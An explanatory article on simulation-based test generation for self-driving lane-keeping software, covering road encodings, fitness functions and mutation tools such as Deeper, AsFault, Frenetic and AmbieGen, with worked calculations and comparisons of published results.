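# Automated test generation for self-driving systems by road search, road mutation and semantic-preserving image change

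## How automated driving is tested, and what the three labels mean

An automated driving system is software that does some or all of the driving in a car. It can be as small as one neural network that turns a camera image into a steering angle, or as large as a full driving stack, with separate parts that detect objects, predict what other road users will do, plan a path and work the controls. The system under test is whichever of these a tester is examining.

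Developers test such software on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulators. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, order these places by how much the tester controls. On a public road the tester controls very little, and dangerous situations are rare. In a simulator the tester sets the map, the weather and the movement of every other vehicle. European Union rules in force since August 2022 call for a minimum set of traffic scenarios and define the minimum tests for lane-keeping assistance (Schütt, Ransiek and colleagues, 2023, *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars*).

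A fixed list of tests can only contain situations its writers thought of, so researchers have built programs that generate driving situations and search for ones the software fails. Much of this work concerns lane-keeping systems, which only steer a car along its lane. Lane keeping is a small part of driving, but its failures are easy to interpret. If a car leaves its lane on a road with no traffic or obstacles, it has failed at following the road.

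### One lane-keeping test, from road points to verdict

A yearly contest at the International Workshop on Search-Based and Fuzz Testing (SBFT) has given the field a common set-up. Research groups submit programs that generate roads, and the organisers run them all under the same conditions. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure, and Biagiola and Klikovits used it again the next year (*SBFT Tool Competition 2024*, 2024).

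The test begins as a list of points on a flat map, 200 metres by 200 metres. The contest software draws a smooth curve through the points to make a road, with the first point as the start and the last as the target. It also checks that the road is valid, meaning that it does not cross itself, has no overly sharp turns and fits on the map. Any driver would fail on a road that no car could follow, so a failure there would not show a fault in the system being tested. Li and colleagues use the term false rejection for the general mistake of failing a system on a test that the vehicle physically cannot pass.

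The simulator then builds a two-lane road across a grass field on a sunny day, puts the car at the start, and lets the system under test drive in the right-hand lane. During the run, the simulator records how much of the car is outside that lane, which *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) calls the "body out of lane percentage". The test oracle is the rule that decides whether a test passed or failed. For lane-keeping, a run counts as an out-of-bounds (OOB) failure if the share of the car outside the lane exceeds a threshold called the OOB tolerance. The generator receives the verdict and can use it to choose the next road. Tests with traffic need richer oracles that detect collisions or broken traffic rules.

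In both contests the organisers set the tolerance at 0.85 for one driving program and 0.1 for the other. A car that drifts until 40% of its body is over the line passes under the first setting and fails under the second. The speed limits also differed, at 70 and 25 km/h, so the two programs' failure counts are not directly comparable.

Running the simulator also takes a long time. Each generator had three hours of real time. CRAG, the generator that won in 2023, tested on average about 278 roads with the faster driving program and 134 with the slower one, or roughly 40 and 80 seconds per road, and these were bare roads on grass. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) used PreScan, a richer commercial simulator, in which a single scenario took up to 20 or 30 minutes on a good desktop machine. The scenarios had 32 settings,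 such as road type, weather and vehicle speed, with more than 2³² combinations. Running them all at 20 minutes each would take over 100,000 years.

*SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) still lists long runs and heavy hardware requirements among the field's main difficulties. It also lists non-determinism, meaning that the same test can end differently when repeated, and the reality gap, the difference between what happens in a simulator and what happens on a road. A tester with only a few hundred runs has to choose them well, and most test generation methods try to do this.

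### The simulators and the two usual test subjects

The contest and much of the road-generation literature use the simulator BeamNG.tech. Its strength is its physics, which models a vehicle as a mesh of masses and springs so that the car flexes and deforms. A Python interface lets a program build roads and start runs. CARLA, an open-source simulator, has towns with traffic, pedestrians, traffic lights and changeable weather, and researchers often use it for full driving stacks.

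The Udacity simulator is simpler. Udacity, an online-education company, made it so that students could train a network to steer round a track. In research papers, the name "Udacity" doesn't always refer to the simulator, because the company also ran a public challenge that produced several steering networks and a large set of dashboard-camera images, and many studies use those without the simulator. Ul Haq and colleagues, for instance, ran three of the challenge networks in PreScan.

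Two driving programs are often used as the system under test. One of them, BeamNG.AI, ships with BeamNG.tech and follows hand-written rules. Biagiola and colleagues describe it as "omniscient" because it receives the geometry of the whole road before the run begins. It then plans a path that holds the car close to the speed limit while keeping it in the lane as far as possible. A setting called the risk factor changes its driving style. According to *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), low values such as 0.7 give smooth driving, while values of 1.2 and above can make the car cut corners. BeamNG.AI uses no camera, so its failures come from planning or control, not from misreading the scene, and a purely visual change, such as a darker sky, cannot affect it.

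DAVE-2 is a neural network that computes a steering command using only the image from one front-facing camera. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues built it at the chip company NVIDIA and described it in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). It has nine layers and about 250,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The team trained it on about 72 hours of human driving by reducing the squared difference between its steering and the driver's. On a typical trip between two towns in New Jersey, it steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another.

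Testing papers that use "DAVE-2" usually train NVIDIA's design afresh in their own simulator rather than use NVIDIA's original weights. For the 2023 contest, the network learned from images and steering angles recorded while a script, rather than a human driver, made BeamNG.AI follow the centre of the lane. The contest report also describes a network with three convolutional layers (which pick out visual features) and five fully connected layers, whereas NVIDIA's has five convolutional and three fully connected. The difference could be deliberate or a mistake in the report, but either way, two studies of DAVE-2 may well have tested different networks.

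DAVE-2 is much smaller than current driving models. Researchers still use it to compare test generators because it is familiar, runs quickly and takes little compute to train. Its failures are weak evidence about the cars now on sale.

### An error in one frame and an error over a drive

There are two ways to test a network like DAVE-2. A model-level test feeds it recorded images and compares each predicted steering angle with the recorded one. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, liken this to unit testing, where a programmer checks one software component by itself. A system-level test puts the network in control of a simulated or real car and tracks where the car goes.

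A network can pass when tested frame by frame but fail when it drives the car. In one scenario that Ul Haq and colleagues generated, the network's error was below 1° on every image, well within the average error of 2.5° they accepted. When the same network drove the same scenario, the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane, which they count as a safety violation.

The 2.5° limit comes from a short calculation that also shows how small steering errors can add up. A car at 30 km/h covers about 22.5 metres in 2.7 seconds, a cautious figure for a driver's reaction time. If it points 2.5° off course for that distance, it ends up about one metre to the side. A 1° error moves it only 40 centimetres in the same time, and hardly at all in a single frame. But if the 1° error stays in the same direction and nothing corrects it, the car is 1.5 metres off after about ten seconds.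 The calculation underestimates the drift, because a steering wheel held at a slightly wrong angle keeps turning the car further off course.

In a model-level test, a steering mistake does not affect the next image, which was recorded from the human driver's position. When the network drives the car, a mistake changes the car's position and therefore the next image. The network may then steer back, or it may face a view unlike anything in its training data and do worse. When training DAVE-2, Bojarski and colleagues added images shifted and rotated away from the lane centre, each with a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds, because a network trained only on good driving would slowly drift off the road. Model-level tests are much faster to run, but several studies have found that their scores poorly predict which networks will fail on the road.

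### Search-based, mutation-based, semantic

Papers on test generation sort themselves under these three labels as if they were rival methods. They are answers to different questions.

A search-based test generator repeatedly proposes tests, runs them, scores them with a fitness function and uses the scores to decide what to try next. For lane-keeping, the score might be the car's largest distance from the centre of the lane, so a road on which the car nearly left its lane ranks above one it followed easily. Many of these generators use evolutionary algorithms, which keep the best tests from each round and use them to create the next.

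"Mutation-based" describes the operator that produces candidate tests. A mutation is a small change to an existing test, called the seed, such as moving one point of a road. The label doesn't specify what happens to the candidates afterwards. For example, a tester can mutate a hundred roads at random and run them all without scoring any.

A semantic-preserving change alters the input but not the correct driving action. For example, adding light rain to a camera image should not change where the car ought to steer, so a large change in the network's steering points to an error even if nobody knows the exact right angle. Testers call this kind of rule, which links two outputs, a metamorphic relation. Bending a road is not semantic-preserving because the correct steering changes too, but it doesn't need to be, since a system-level oracle only has to check whether the car is in its lane.

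One tool can therefore carry several labels. DeepJanus, for example, generates roads by mutation and selects among them by search, though *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) describes it as search-based. It looks for pairs of nearly identical roads where the car stays in its lane on one and leaves it on the other. It starts from seed roads, each a smooth curve through a few control points, and mutates them to make new candidates, excluding roads that cross themselves or run off the map. The steering network then drives the candidates in a simulator, and two fitness functions guide selection. One rewards closeness to the boundary between driving correctly and failing. The other rewards similarity within a pair and difference from the cases already found.

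If DeepJanus outperformed another generator, the cause might be its mutations, its fitness functions or its way of keeping a varied collection, and the total number of failures would not show which. Any comparison between "search" and "mutation" has this problem. In their survey, Schütt and colleagues avoid both words and sort methods by starting point. Altering a scenario means starting from one concrete case and changing a value, while exploring means starting from a range of values and sampling within it. Evolutionary algorithms appear under both headings, and Schütt and colleagues concede that the two are sometimes hard to tell apart.

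A search can also guide image changes. Riccio and Tonella note that methods for editing raw inputs such as camera images use a score as a guide, for example whether the output is wrong or how many of the network's internal units the image activates. A program that thickened the fog a little each round and kept the images that changed the steering most from its original value would combine mutation, search and a semantic constraint.

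"Semantic" can cause confusion because it also describes tests built from a meaningful description, where there is no original to preserve. *Multi-modal Traffic Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Tu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) presents TrafficComposer, which turns a few sentences about a traffic situation and a picture of one into a scenario that runs in the simulators CARLA or LGSVL. Mutation programs can then use such scenarios as seeds, so the labels can overlap here too.

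"Mutation" has an older use in software engineering. In mutation testing, a tester plants a small fault in a program, say by replacing an "and" with an "or", and reruns the existing tests to see whether any fail. The share of planted faults that the tests catch measures how good the tests are. Road mutation changes the road to find faults in the driving software, whereas mutation testing adds faults to that software to measure how well the test roads expose them.

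## Representing a road and scoring how hard it is

A search program changes a road by changing a list of numbers, called the road representation, which other code turns into a road. A small mutation is a small change to these numbers. Depending on the encoding, it may shift one bend slightly or move half the road across the map.

### Control points

A simulator such as BeamNG.tech builds a road from a sequence of points. The simplest encoding lists the coordinates of every point, but this would give the search far too many numbers, and changing one alone would put a kink in the road. DeepJanus and the tools that copied its encoding instead store a few control points, which are all the search alters. They compute a denser set of points with a Catmull-Rom spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces joined end to end, and the simulator builds the road from those. *Machine Learning Testing in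 an ADAS Case Study* (Moghadam, Borg and colleagues, 2022) uses this encoding in its road generator, Deeper.

Each piece of the spline depends on four control points, the two at its ends and the next one on either side. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) gives an example road with nine control points whose curve passes through only seven, because the first and last have no outer neighbour and only shape the end pieces. Moving one control point therefore changes at most four pieces, two before it and two after it.

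A Bézier curve also starts from control points, but it averages all of them at every position along the road. With four points the formula is

B(t) = (1 − t)³ P₀ + 3(1 − t)² t P₁ + 3(1 − t) t² P₂ + t³ P₃

where t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The curve touches P₀ and P₃, while P₁ and P₂ only pull it towards them. *Automatic Map Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2022) uses this form for the centre lines of lanes. The method there puts the two inner points where they make the lane leave and arrive in the required directions, each at half the end-to-end distance from its own end.

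Klück, Klampfl and Wotawa (2021), in *Automatic Generation of Challenging Road Networks for ALKS Testing* (ALKS stands for automated lane keep system), encode a whole road with seven Bézier control points. They note that moving any one point affects the whole road. The effect weakens with distance from the point. In a single curve with seven points, the middle point has a weight of 20(1 − t)³t³, which is about 0.31 halfway along and 0.015 at t = 0.1. Moving it by 10 metres therefore shifts the middle of the road by about 3 metres and the part near the start by about 15 centimetres.

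### Curvature and angles

The third encoding records how sharply the road bends at each step instead of its position. Curvature, written κ, is the change in heading per metre of road, or one divided by the radius of the bend. A straight road has curvature 0, and a bend with a 50-metre radius has curvature 0.02 per metre. *Generation of Complex Road Networks Using a Simplified Logical Description* (2020) points out that a start point, an initial heading and the curvature over distance uniquely determine a road's course. Papers often call this encoding the Frenet form, after the Frenet frame, a set of axes that moves along a curve and turns with it.

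To get back to map coordinates, a program adds up the bends. *Predictive Control for Driving under Uncertain Road Geometry Estimated from Onboard Vision* (2025) gives the continuous version, in which heading is the integral of curvature and position is the integral of the heading's cosine and sine. In steps of length Δs, this becomes

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + κₖ Δs

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δs cos θₖ

yₖ₊₁ = yₖ + Δs sin θₖ

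where θ is the heading in radians.

If each step is 10 metres long and the curvature is 0.02 per metre, each step turns the road by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 radians, about 11.5 degrees. Five steps turn it by one radian, about 57 degrees.

Curvature also limits speed. A car going round a bend of radius R at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/R, and its tyres can supply at most μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravity. The top cornering speed is therefore √(μgR). With a friction coefficient of 0.8, roughly that of dry asphalt, and a radius of 50 metres, the top speed is about 71 km/h. Raising the curvature from 0.02 to 0.025 per metre reduces the radius to 40 metres and the top speed to about 64 km/h. The contest organisers set BeamNG.AI's speed limit at 70 km/h, so the car can just take the first bend at full speed, while the second tests whether it brakes enough.

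Raising only the first of the five curvatures to 0.025 turns the road by an extra 0.05 radians, about 3 degrees, at that step and adds the same amount to every later heading. The rest of the road keeps its shape but pivots around the changed step. A point 100 metres further on moves sideways by about 5 metres, and a point 10 metres further on by only half a metre. The same curvature change therefore moves the road much more on the map when it is made near the start of the list than near the end.

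Tools differ in how many curvatures they use. *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for Online Test Generation for Cyber Physical Systems* (Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres, 2022) uses five values with a step length of 15, and every road starts at the bottom middle of the map, heading straight up. Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres fix the start because moving or rotating a whole road should not change how well the car drives it. *Representation Improvement in Latent Space for Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Humeniuk and Khomh, 2025) uses 17 values. Both tools keep each value between −0.07 and 0.07 and, when generating random roads, limit the change from one value to the next to 0.05.

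When all segments have the same length Δs, the angle between neighboring segments is the curvature multiplied by that length, κΔs. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) uses a variant that stores each segment's length and its angle to the horizontal axis. One of its roads has angles of −90, −110, 173, −120 and −140 degrees and lengths of 10, 20, 18, 17 and 15. The road turns by 20 degrees, then by 77 in the same direction, then back by 67, and finally by 20 in the first direction.

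If each segment's angle is measured against a fixed axis, a mutation that turns a 20-metre segment by 10 degrees shifts the rest of the road by about 3.5 metres without rotating it. If each angle is measured against the previous segment, the same mutation also rotates the rest of the road, which moves a point 100 metres further on by about 17 metres.

### Which roads are valid

The contest checks that a road does not cross itself, has no overly sharp turns and stays inside the map. Moghadam and colleagues also list a fourth requirement, that the road's start and end differ. They count a turn as too sharp if it forces the car into the opposite lane.

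In *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding*, Blattner, Kehrer and colleagues (2024) say they know of no clear definition of an overly sharp turn in the literature. Their generator accepts curvatures up to 0.1, a radius of 10 metres, while the bound of 0.07 means a radius of about 14 metres. At a friction coefficient of 0.8, the top speeds on these bends are about 32 and 38 km/h. If one tool is limited to gentler bends than another, that may explain some of the difference in their failure counts.

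How often a generator produces invalid roads depends heavily on the encoding. Peltomäki and colleagues generated 5,000 random roads with each of two encodings. The chance of a valid road was 0.0036 when they picked six points anywhere on the map and 0.48 when they picked five curvatures, so a random search needs about 280 attempts per valid road with free points and about two with curvatures. Their random generator spent half a second per valid road, almost all of it on the validity check, which implies about a quarter of a second per attempt. At that rate, checking would take more than a minute per valid road with free points, while running the test took only about 20 seconds.

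But the comparison makes control points look weaker than they are. Six points scattered over a 200-metre map produce long zigzags, while the curvature roads take short steps with bounded turns. A tool can put similar bounds on control points. Moghadam and colleagues, for example, limit the angle and length of road segments when they create most of their initial roads. *SWAT tool at SBST* (2021) describes a generator that adds one stretch of road at a time, placing each so that it does not cross earlier ones. Swat had the highest ratio of valid to generated roads among the tools in the 2021 contest.

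The Bézier form makes it easy to keep a road inside the map. Its weights are never negative and add up to one, so the curve stays inside the area its control points span. If all the control points lie well inside the map, so does the road. A Catmull-Rom curve can bulge outside that area. In the contest runs that Klück, Klampfl and Wotawa (2021) report in *GABezier at the SBST 2021 Tool Competition*, none of the Bézier roads crossed itself, and every invalid one was too sharp.

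How a search uses the encoding also matters. Klück and colleagues tried their Bézier encoding with three versions of a genetic algorithm, an evolutionary search that both recombines and mutates roads.

| Version | Time per run | Runs | Roads generated | Invalid | Failing roads per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keeps searching after a failure | 5,000 s | 4 | 1,408 | 136 (10%) | 30 |
| B: restarts from random roads after each failure | 5,000 s | 4 | 1,419 | 227 (16%) | 2 |
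| C: restarts, preferring valid roads | 10,000 s | 2 | 434 | 46 (11%) | 5 |

Restarting raised the share of invalid roads, presumably because random roads break the rules more often than roads that have survived selection. Version C lowered the share again, but its validity check was slow, and it generated less than a third as many roads in the same time. Over 20,000 seconds it found 10 failing roads, compared with 8 for version B, so the gain could be due to chance.

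Version A mostly found the same road again and again, so its large apparent lead over version B is misleading. Klück and colleagues measured the similarity of roads with the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk along one road and a dog along the other without either turning back. Version A's failing roads were on average only 2 to 8 units apart. In the three version B runs with more than one failure, the average was between 84 and 120.

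Recombining two roads can also produce an invalid road. Crossover, the usual operator, cuts both parents at some point and swaps the tails. If the roads are stored as control points, each tail keeps its place on the map, so the new road may have to turn sharply to reach it. Moghadam and colleagues found that the children usually either resembled their parents or were invalid, and they gave crossover a rate of 0.3, against 0.7 for mutation. If the roads are stored as curvatures, the tail attaches smoothly wherever the first part ends, although the combined road can still run off the map or into itself.

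### Does the encoding change what a search finds?

Most road generators differ in encoding, search algorithm and score all at once, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the encoding. In *Analysis of Road Representations in Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), Castellano, Cetinkaya and Arcaini used search-based testing with six road encodings on the lane-keeping part of a driving system in BeamNG.tech. They searched for roads on which the car drives off its lane, and compared the encodings by the failures triggered and the diversity of the roads. All three also helped build Frenetic, a generator from the same year that searches over curvatures.

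Their published code includes a study of hyper-parameters, the settings of the search itself, such as population size (the number of roads kept in each round). This is a sensible precaution, since an encoding can look bad just because the settings suit a different one. Evidence on how much the settings matter is mixed. *Using genetic algorithms for automating automated lane-keeping system testing* (2022), a longer study of the Bézier approach, found that population size was the most influential setting for every method, but the best settings significantly improved results for only one.

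Humeniuk and Khomh measured how much an encoding can affect the search. They trained a neural network to translate each list of 17 curvatures into another list of 17 numbers and back, and then searched over the new list. Across two test problems, lane keeping and a drone that avoids obstacles, this found 3 to 4.6 times as many failures as the baseline methods. Part of the gain comes from the training data. The network had learned from 10,000 roads that an earlier search had selected for sharp bends, so even a random list of the new numbers tends to decode into a hard road.

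### Scoring the drive

The test oracle returns only pass or fail, which is too coarse to guide a search because every road would have the same score until the first failure. Fitness functions also grade the passing roads.

One common difficulty score is based on the car's distance from the lane centre. Moghadam and colleagues subtract that distance from half the lane width and look for roads that make the result as small as possible. In a lane 4 metres wide, the score is 1.5 if the car strays at most half a metre from the centre and 0.2 if it strays as far as 1.8 metres. A negative score means the middle of the car has left the lane.

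The other choice uses the share of the car's body outside the lane. Peltomäki and colleagues score each road by the largest share outside during the drive. Humeniuk and Khomh require at least 15% of the car to stay inside the lane, and define the margin as the smallest share inside minus 0.15. A car that is 40% outside at its worst has a margin of 0.45, and one that is 90% outside has a margin of −0.05 and has failed.

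The share matches the oracle, but it stays constant over much of the car's possible drift. If a car 1.8 metres wide drives parallel to a 4-metre lane, its centre can move 1.1 metres to either side of the lane's centre before the share rises above 0. The share reaches 50% at 2 metres, passes the contest's 0.85 tolerance at about 2.6 metres, and stays at 100% from 2.9 metres on. A mutation that increases the drift from 20 centimetres to one metre makes the road a good deal harder and would change the lane distance, but the share stays at 0, so a search that uses the share would not favour the new road.

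How much this matters depends on the driver. In the experiments of Peltomäki and colleagues, BeamNG.AI drove without a speed limit and random roads scored about 0.25 on average, so the search had nonzero scores to guide it from the start. The car went more than 95% out of its lane on only about 9 of 338 random roads on average. A more careful driver would produce many more scores of zero.

Distance scores do not guarantee progress either. The Bézier generator used such a score in the 2021 contest, and one of its runs tried 357 valid roads without finding a failure, while another run with identical settings found 120 failures. The result seems to depend largely on whether the initial roads lie near a failure.

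Distance can also give a road a high score when the car is driving well. Blattner and colleagues argue that good drivers move to the outside of the lane before a bend, because the wider line reduces the sideways force. They replaced distance with a neural network that estimates the probability that the car will leave its lane at each point of a road, and they add up these probabilities. The network correctly identified only 52% of the points where cars had left the lane, but 96% of the points where they had not. The search also exploited flaws in this score by producing jagged, unrealistic roads, so the team added a smoothing step.

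Some scores need no simulation. Humeniuk and Khomh selected their 10,000 training roads by maximum curvature, giving low scores to roads beyond the allowed limit. This is reasonable given the cornering-speed formula, but the score does not depend on the system under test, so two driving programs with quite different weaknesses would get the same ranking of roads.

A harder problem is that similar roads can have very different scores. Peltomäki and colleagues show two nearly identical six-point roads that, they argue, a human would drive equally well. The car scored 0.26 on one and 0.99 on the other. Evolutionary search relies on roads similar to a good one also being good, and where that fails, mutating a promising road is little better than guessing. Tyre grip is one possible cause, since a car that slightly exceeds its cornering limit slides instead of following the bend.

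Scores are also noisy because driving systems and their simulators are often non-deterministic, as *Generating Intended Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a poster from Japan's National Institute of Informatics, points out. Noise distorts a search more than a fixed list of tests, because the search keeps the highest scores, and some of those are high only by chance. If a car fails one run in ten on some kind of road, a search that tries 300 such roads once each will report about 30 failures, but the car will pass most of those roads on a second run.

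Running each road several times and averaging the scores would fix this, but it takes several times as many runs. Averaging a road's score with those of the most similar roads already run needs no extra runs. This works only where similar roads behave alike, and the pair that scored 0.26 and 0.99 did not.

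## Generating roads by mutation

Most published tools that generate roads by mutation connect the encoding and the score with nearly the same loop.

### The loop, step by step

Moghadam and colleagues describe the loop in detail for Deeper, their control-point tool. Deeper keeps a population of 70 roads, which it starts from seeds. Plain random roads made poor seeds because the search did not find failing roads in a reasonable time when the OOB tolerance was high. The team therefore prepared the initial population in advance. 90% of it came from a better random generator, which also varies the length and maximum angle of segments. The other 10% came from an earlier five-hour run of an older version of Deeper, and on those roads the car had already gone more than halfway out of its lane. Those five hours do not count towards the time budget of later runs, which gives Deeper an advantage over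 a tool that starts without seeds.

Next, the program picks a parent. Deeper draws three roads at random and takes the one with the best score, a method called tournament selection. A mediocre road can still be picked if the other two score worse, which keeps some variety in the population.

Deeper mutates a road by picking one control point and changing its x or y coordinate by a random amount. A setting controls how strongly the random draw favours small changes.

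A mutated road may cross itself or leave the map. When this happens, Deeper tries another control point, and DeepJanus repeats the mutation until the road is valid. AmbieGen adds the invalid road to the population but gives it a score of zero, so that selection removes it. Fewer tools repair the road. One is AdaFrenetic, a variant of the curvature-based tool Frenetic, which adjusts the road points to produce fewer invalid tests (*AdaFrenetic at the SBST 2022 Tool Competition* (2022)).

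The simulator then runs the valid road, and the program scores the drive and selects which roads to keep. Deeper has two versions of the selection step. In one, it picks the next 70 roads from 70 parents and 30 children, so a good road can stay for the whole run. In the other, it picks them from 100 children and discards every parent. Keeping parents preserves near-failures, but also roads that scored well once by luck.

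A minimal version of the loop looks like this:

```
population = N valid seed roads, each simulated and scored
failures = empty list

while time remains:
    parent = best-scoring of 3 roads drawn at random from population
    repeat up to 5 times:
        child = copy of parent with one randomly chosen number changed
        if child is a valid road: stop repeating
    if child is not valid: go to the next round

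    drive = simulate(child)
    child.score = largest distance from the lane centre during drive
    if the oracle reports a failure: add child to failures

    worst = lowest-scoring road in population
    if child.score > worst.score: replace worst with child

return failures
```

Random mutation ignores the score, picks every parent at random and always replaces a random road with the child. Each road still passes or fails in the simulator, but the result doesn't affect the next road. The population drifts away from the seeds in small random steps, and the failure rate depends on which roads lie near the seeds.

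Random mutation is the right baseline for measuring the score's contribution because it keeps the seeds and operators and removes only the feedback. The experiments below mostly use other baselines, such as fresh random roads or a competing tool, which change several things at once.

### Replacing segments in a road network

AsFault, which Gambi, Müller and Fraser published in 2019, works with road segments rather than single numbers. *Evolutionary Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Müller, 2018) describes the method. A road is a chain of segments, each either a straight stretch or a turn with its own angle and radius. The program starts at the edge of a square map and adds random segments until the road leaves the map. If a segment would make the road cross itself, the program backs up and tries another. It also discards segments that lead away from the point opposite the start.

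A mutation replaces one random road segment with a new one and moves the rest of the road to fit. AsFault also recombines tests in two ways. "Join" cuts one road from each of two parents and exchanges the ends. "Merge" distributes the roads of two parents between two new road networks. All three operations often give invalid results, so the program retries them, becoming more likely to stop after each failure.

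Each run evolved 25 tests of BeamNG.AI over 50 generations. Müller scored a test by the largest distance between the lane centre and the midpoint of the car's rear axle. The failure count is the number of separate times that midpoint left the lane, so one road can produce several failures. Diversity is the share of all possible pairs of neighbouring segment types that appear in the 25 tests. The table gives averages over repeated runs with a cautious driver.

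| Set-up | Failure episodes in the final 25 tests | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Random single roads | 28.4 | 0.30% |
| Evolved single roads | 47.0 | 0.13% |
| Evolved networks, 2 km map | 98.2 | 0.13% |
| Evolved networks, 1 km map | 74.2 | 0.06% |
| Evolved networks, 2 km map, reward for uniqueness | 72.4 | 0.16% |
| As above, with mutation attempted on every child instead of half | 75.6 | 0.15% |

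The comparison with random roads overstates the advantage of the search. Müller generated 50 random suites of 25 roads and kept the suite with the most failures. The genetic algorithm also ran about 1,250 tests, but it could keep individual good roads and drop the rest. If the random baseline had used the best 25 of all 1,250 roads, its total would almost certainly have been higher. The gap between 28 and 47 failures therefore reflects the benefit of both selecting good roads and changing them.

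Going from single roads to networks doubled the number of failures, partly because the tests became longer. AsFault samples several routes in each network and takes the longest. The failures are not counted per kilometre, so the increase does not show whether intersections are harder than bends, although Müller saw BeamNG.AI turn into the wrong lane at some intersections. Smaller maps looked more efficient, with three quarters as many failures as larger maps in little more than half the time.

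The search found failures but made the tests less diverse. The evolved single roads covered fewer than half as many segment pairs as the random ones, and their coverage shrank over the generations. To counter this, Müller multiplied each test's score by its uniqueness, which is one minus its average overlap with the other tests. Diversity rose from 0.13% to 0.16% and the failure count fell from 98 to 72, but Müller reports neither difference as statistically significant. That is surprising for the failure count, because the gap is more than twice the standard deviation between runs. It looks more like a real trade-off between finding failures and slightly increasing variety.

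Doubling the mutation rate made almost no difference (last two rows). If the search keeps selecting descendants of the same few roads, mutating them more often does not move it away from those roads.

The failure count is also flawed because each excursion from the lane counts once, however long it lasts. A reckless driver produced slightly fewer failures than the cautious one, 44 against 47, because it stayed out of the lane for longer each time.

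### Changing curvatures and angles

Frenetic, built for the 2021 contest, stores a road as a list of curvatures and mutates the list. Group MMM's *Frenetic algorithm excels at SBST Competition!* classes it as a genetic approach. The search tries to maximise the car's distance from the lane centre (Arcaini, Castellano and colleagues, 2021). The team later released the encoding and the genetic algorithm as a Python library (*Frenetic-lib*). One of the library's operators deletes a few randomly chosen curvatures from a road that has at least ten (*Source code for freneticlib.core.mutation.mutators*). This shortens the road and turns everything after each deletion, so it changes the road much more than slightly changing one value does.

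Once the car fails on a road, Frenetic transforms the whole road, because a small change would usually give the same failure again. For example, it reverses the order of the curvatures or flips their signs, which turns left bends into right bends. A mirrored road is a different test for a car that drives in the right-hand lane, because the car is now on the inside of bends it previously took on the outside. Whether the car passes or fails, the tester learns more than from a repeat of the first failure.

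Frenetic's main weakness is that many of its roads are invalid. A curvature list always gives a smooth road, but the road can cross itself, and Blattner and colleagues report that about 50% of Frenetic's tests are valid. FreneticV, a later version, generates fewer self-crossing roads. An invalid road wastes only the time needed to check it, so halving the number of invalid roads brings a modest benefit unless the contest or the tester limits how many roads a tool may generate.

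OptAngle searches over relative angles, which behave like curvatures under mutation: one change swings the whole of the remaining road.

### Scoring roads with a simplified car

AmbieGen generates roads without running the simulator. Humeniuk, Antoniol and Khomh (2022), in *AmbieGen tool at the SBST 2022 Tool Competition*, encode a road as a table with one column per segment. Each column holds the segment's type (straight, right or left) and either a length of 5 to 50 metres or a turning angle of 5 to 85 degrees. Their example road has 15 metres of straight, three right turns of 60, 60 and 75 degrees, and then 5 metres of straight.

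One mutation swaps two segments and the other changes one value. Swapping the first and last turns in the example gives 75, 60 and 60 degrees. The road changes shape but still turns 195 degrees in total, so it ends up pointing in the same direction as before. Changing a turn from 60 to 20 degrees rotates the rest of the road by 40 degrees. The swap therefore usually changes the road less, though it can still move the road off the map.

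AmbieGen scores a road by calculating how a simplified car would drive it. The car model merges the wheels on each axle into one, as on a bicycle, and steers with a standard path-following rule. With a population of 100 roads and 75 generations, one search scores about 7,500 roads. Simulating them in BeamNG.tech, at 40 seconds each, would take more than 80 hours.

The model is crude enough that *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* uses a version of it as a standalone benchmark, in which the road has no lanes and the car is a single point.

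AmbieGen scores each road on its largest deviation from the lane centre in the simplified model and on its novelty, meaning its difference from a reference such as the road with the largest deviation so far. It balances the two scores with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with several goals. NSGA-II ranks roads by dominance instead of adding the scores together. One road dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. Suppose road A has a deviation of 3 metres and a novelty of 0.2, B has 2 metres and 0.6, and C has 1.8 metres and 0.5. B dominates C, but neither A nor B dominates the other, so both are kept ahead of C. When too many roads have the same rank, the algorithm keeps those whose scores lie furthest from their neighbours' scores.

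In the 2022 contest, AmbieGen had one hour to generate roads and two hours to run them, and the organisers repeated each set-up ten times. It found 90.4 failures on average with BeamNG.AI and 15.3 with DAVE-2, and about 97% of its roads were valid. Humeniuk and colleagues attribute the difference to speed, since DAVE-2 drove at half BeamNG.AI's limit. The simplified car that AmbieGen uses for every system under test may also contribute. Like BeamNG.AI, that car follows a path it knows in advance, so it may predict the failures of a network that steers from images less well.

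Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol (2023) compare *AmbieGen* with random search and Frenetic on BeamNG.AI over 30 runs of two hours. AmbieGen and Frenetic found about 14 failures each, and random search found 9. AmbieGen's framework includes a random search that uses the same scoring code. If these runs used that version, the roughly five extra failures are a fairer estimate than Müller's of how much evolving the roads adds beyond selecting good ones.

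The totals of 90 and 14 are hard to reconcile, because the tool, driver, speed limit and tolerance were the same. At the 2023 contest's pace of 40 seconds per road, two hours allow about 180 roads, so 90 failures would mean that the car failed on half of them. The extra hour for generating roads or a faster computer may explain part of the gap, but neither paper discusses it. Failure counts from different papers are not comparable even when the stated settings match.

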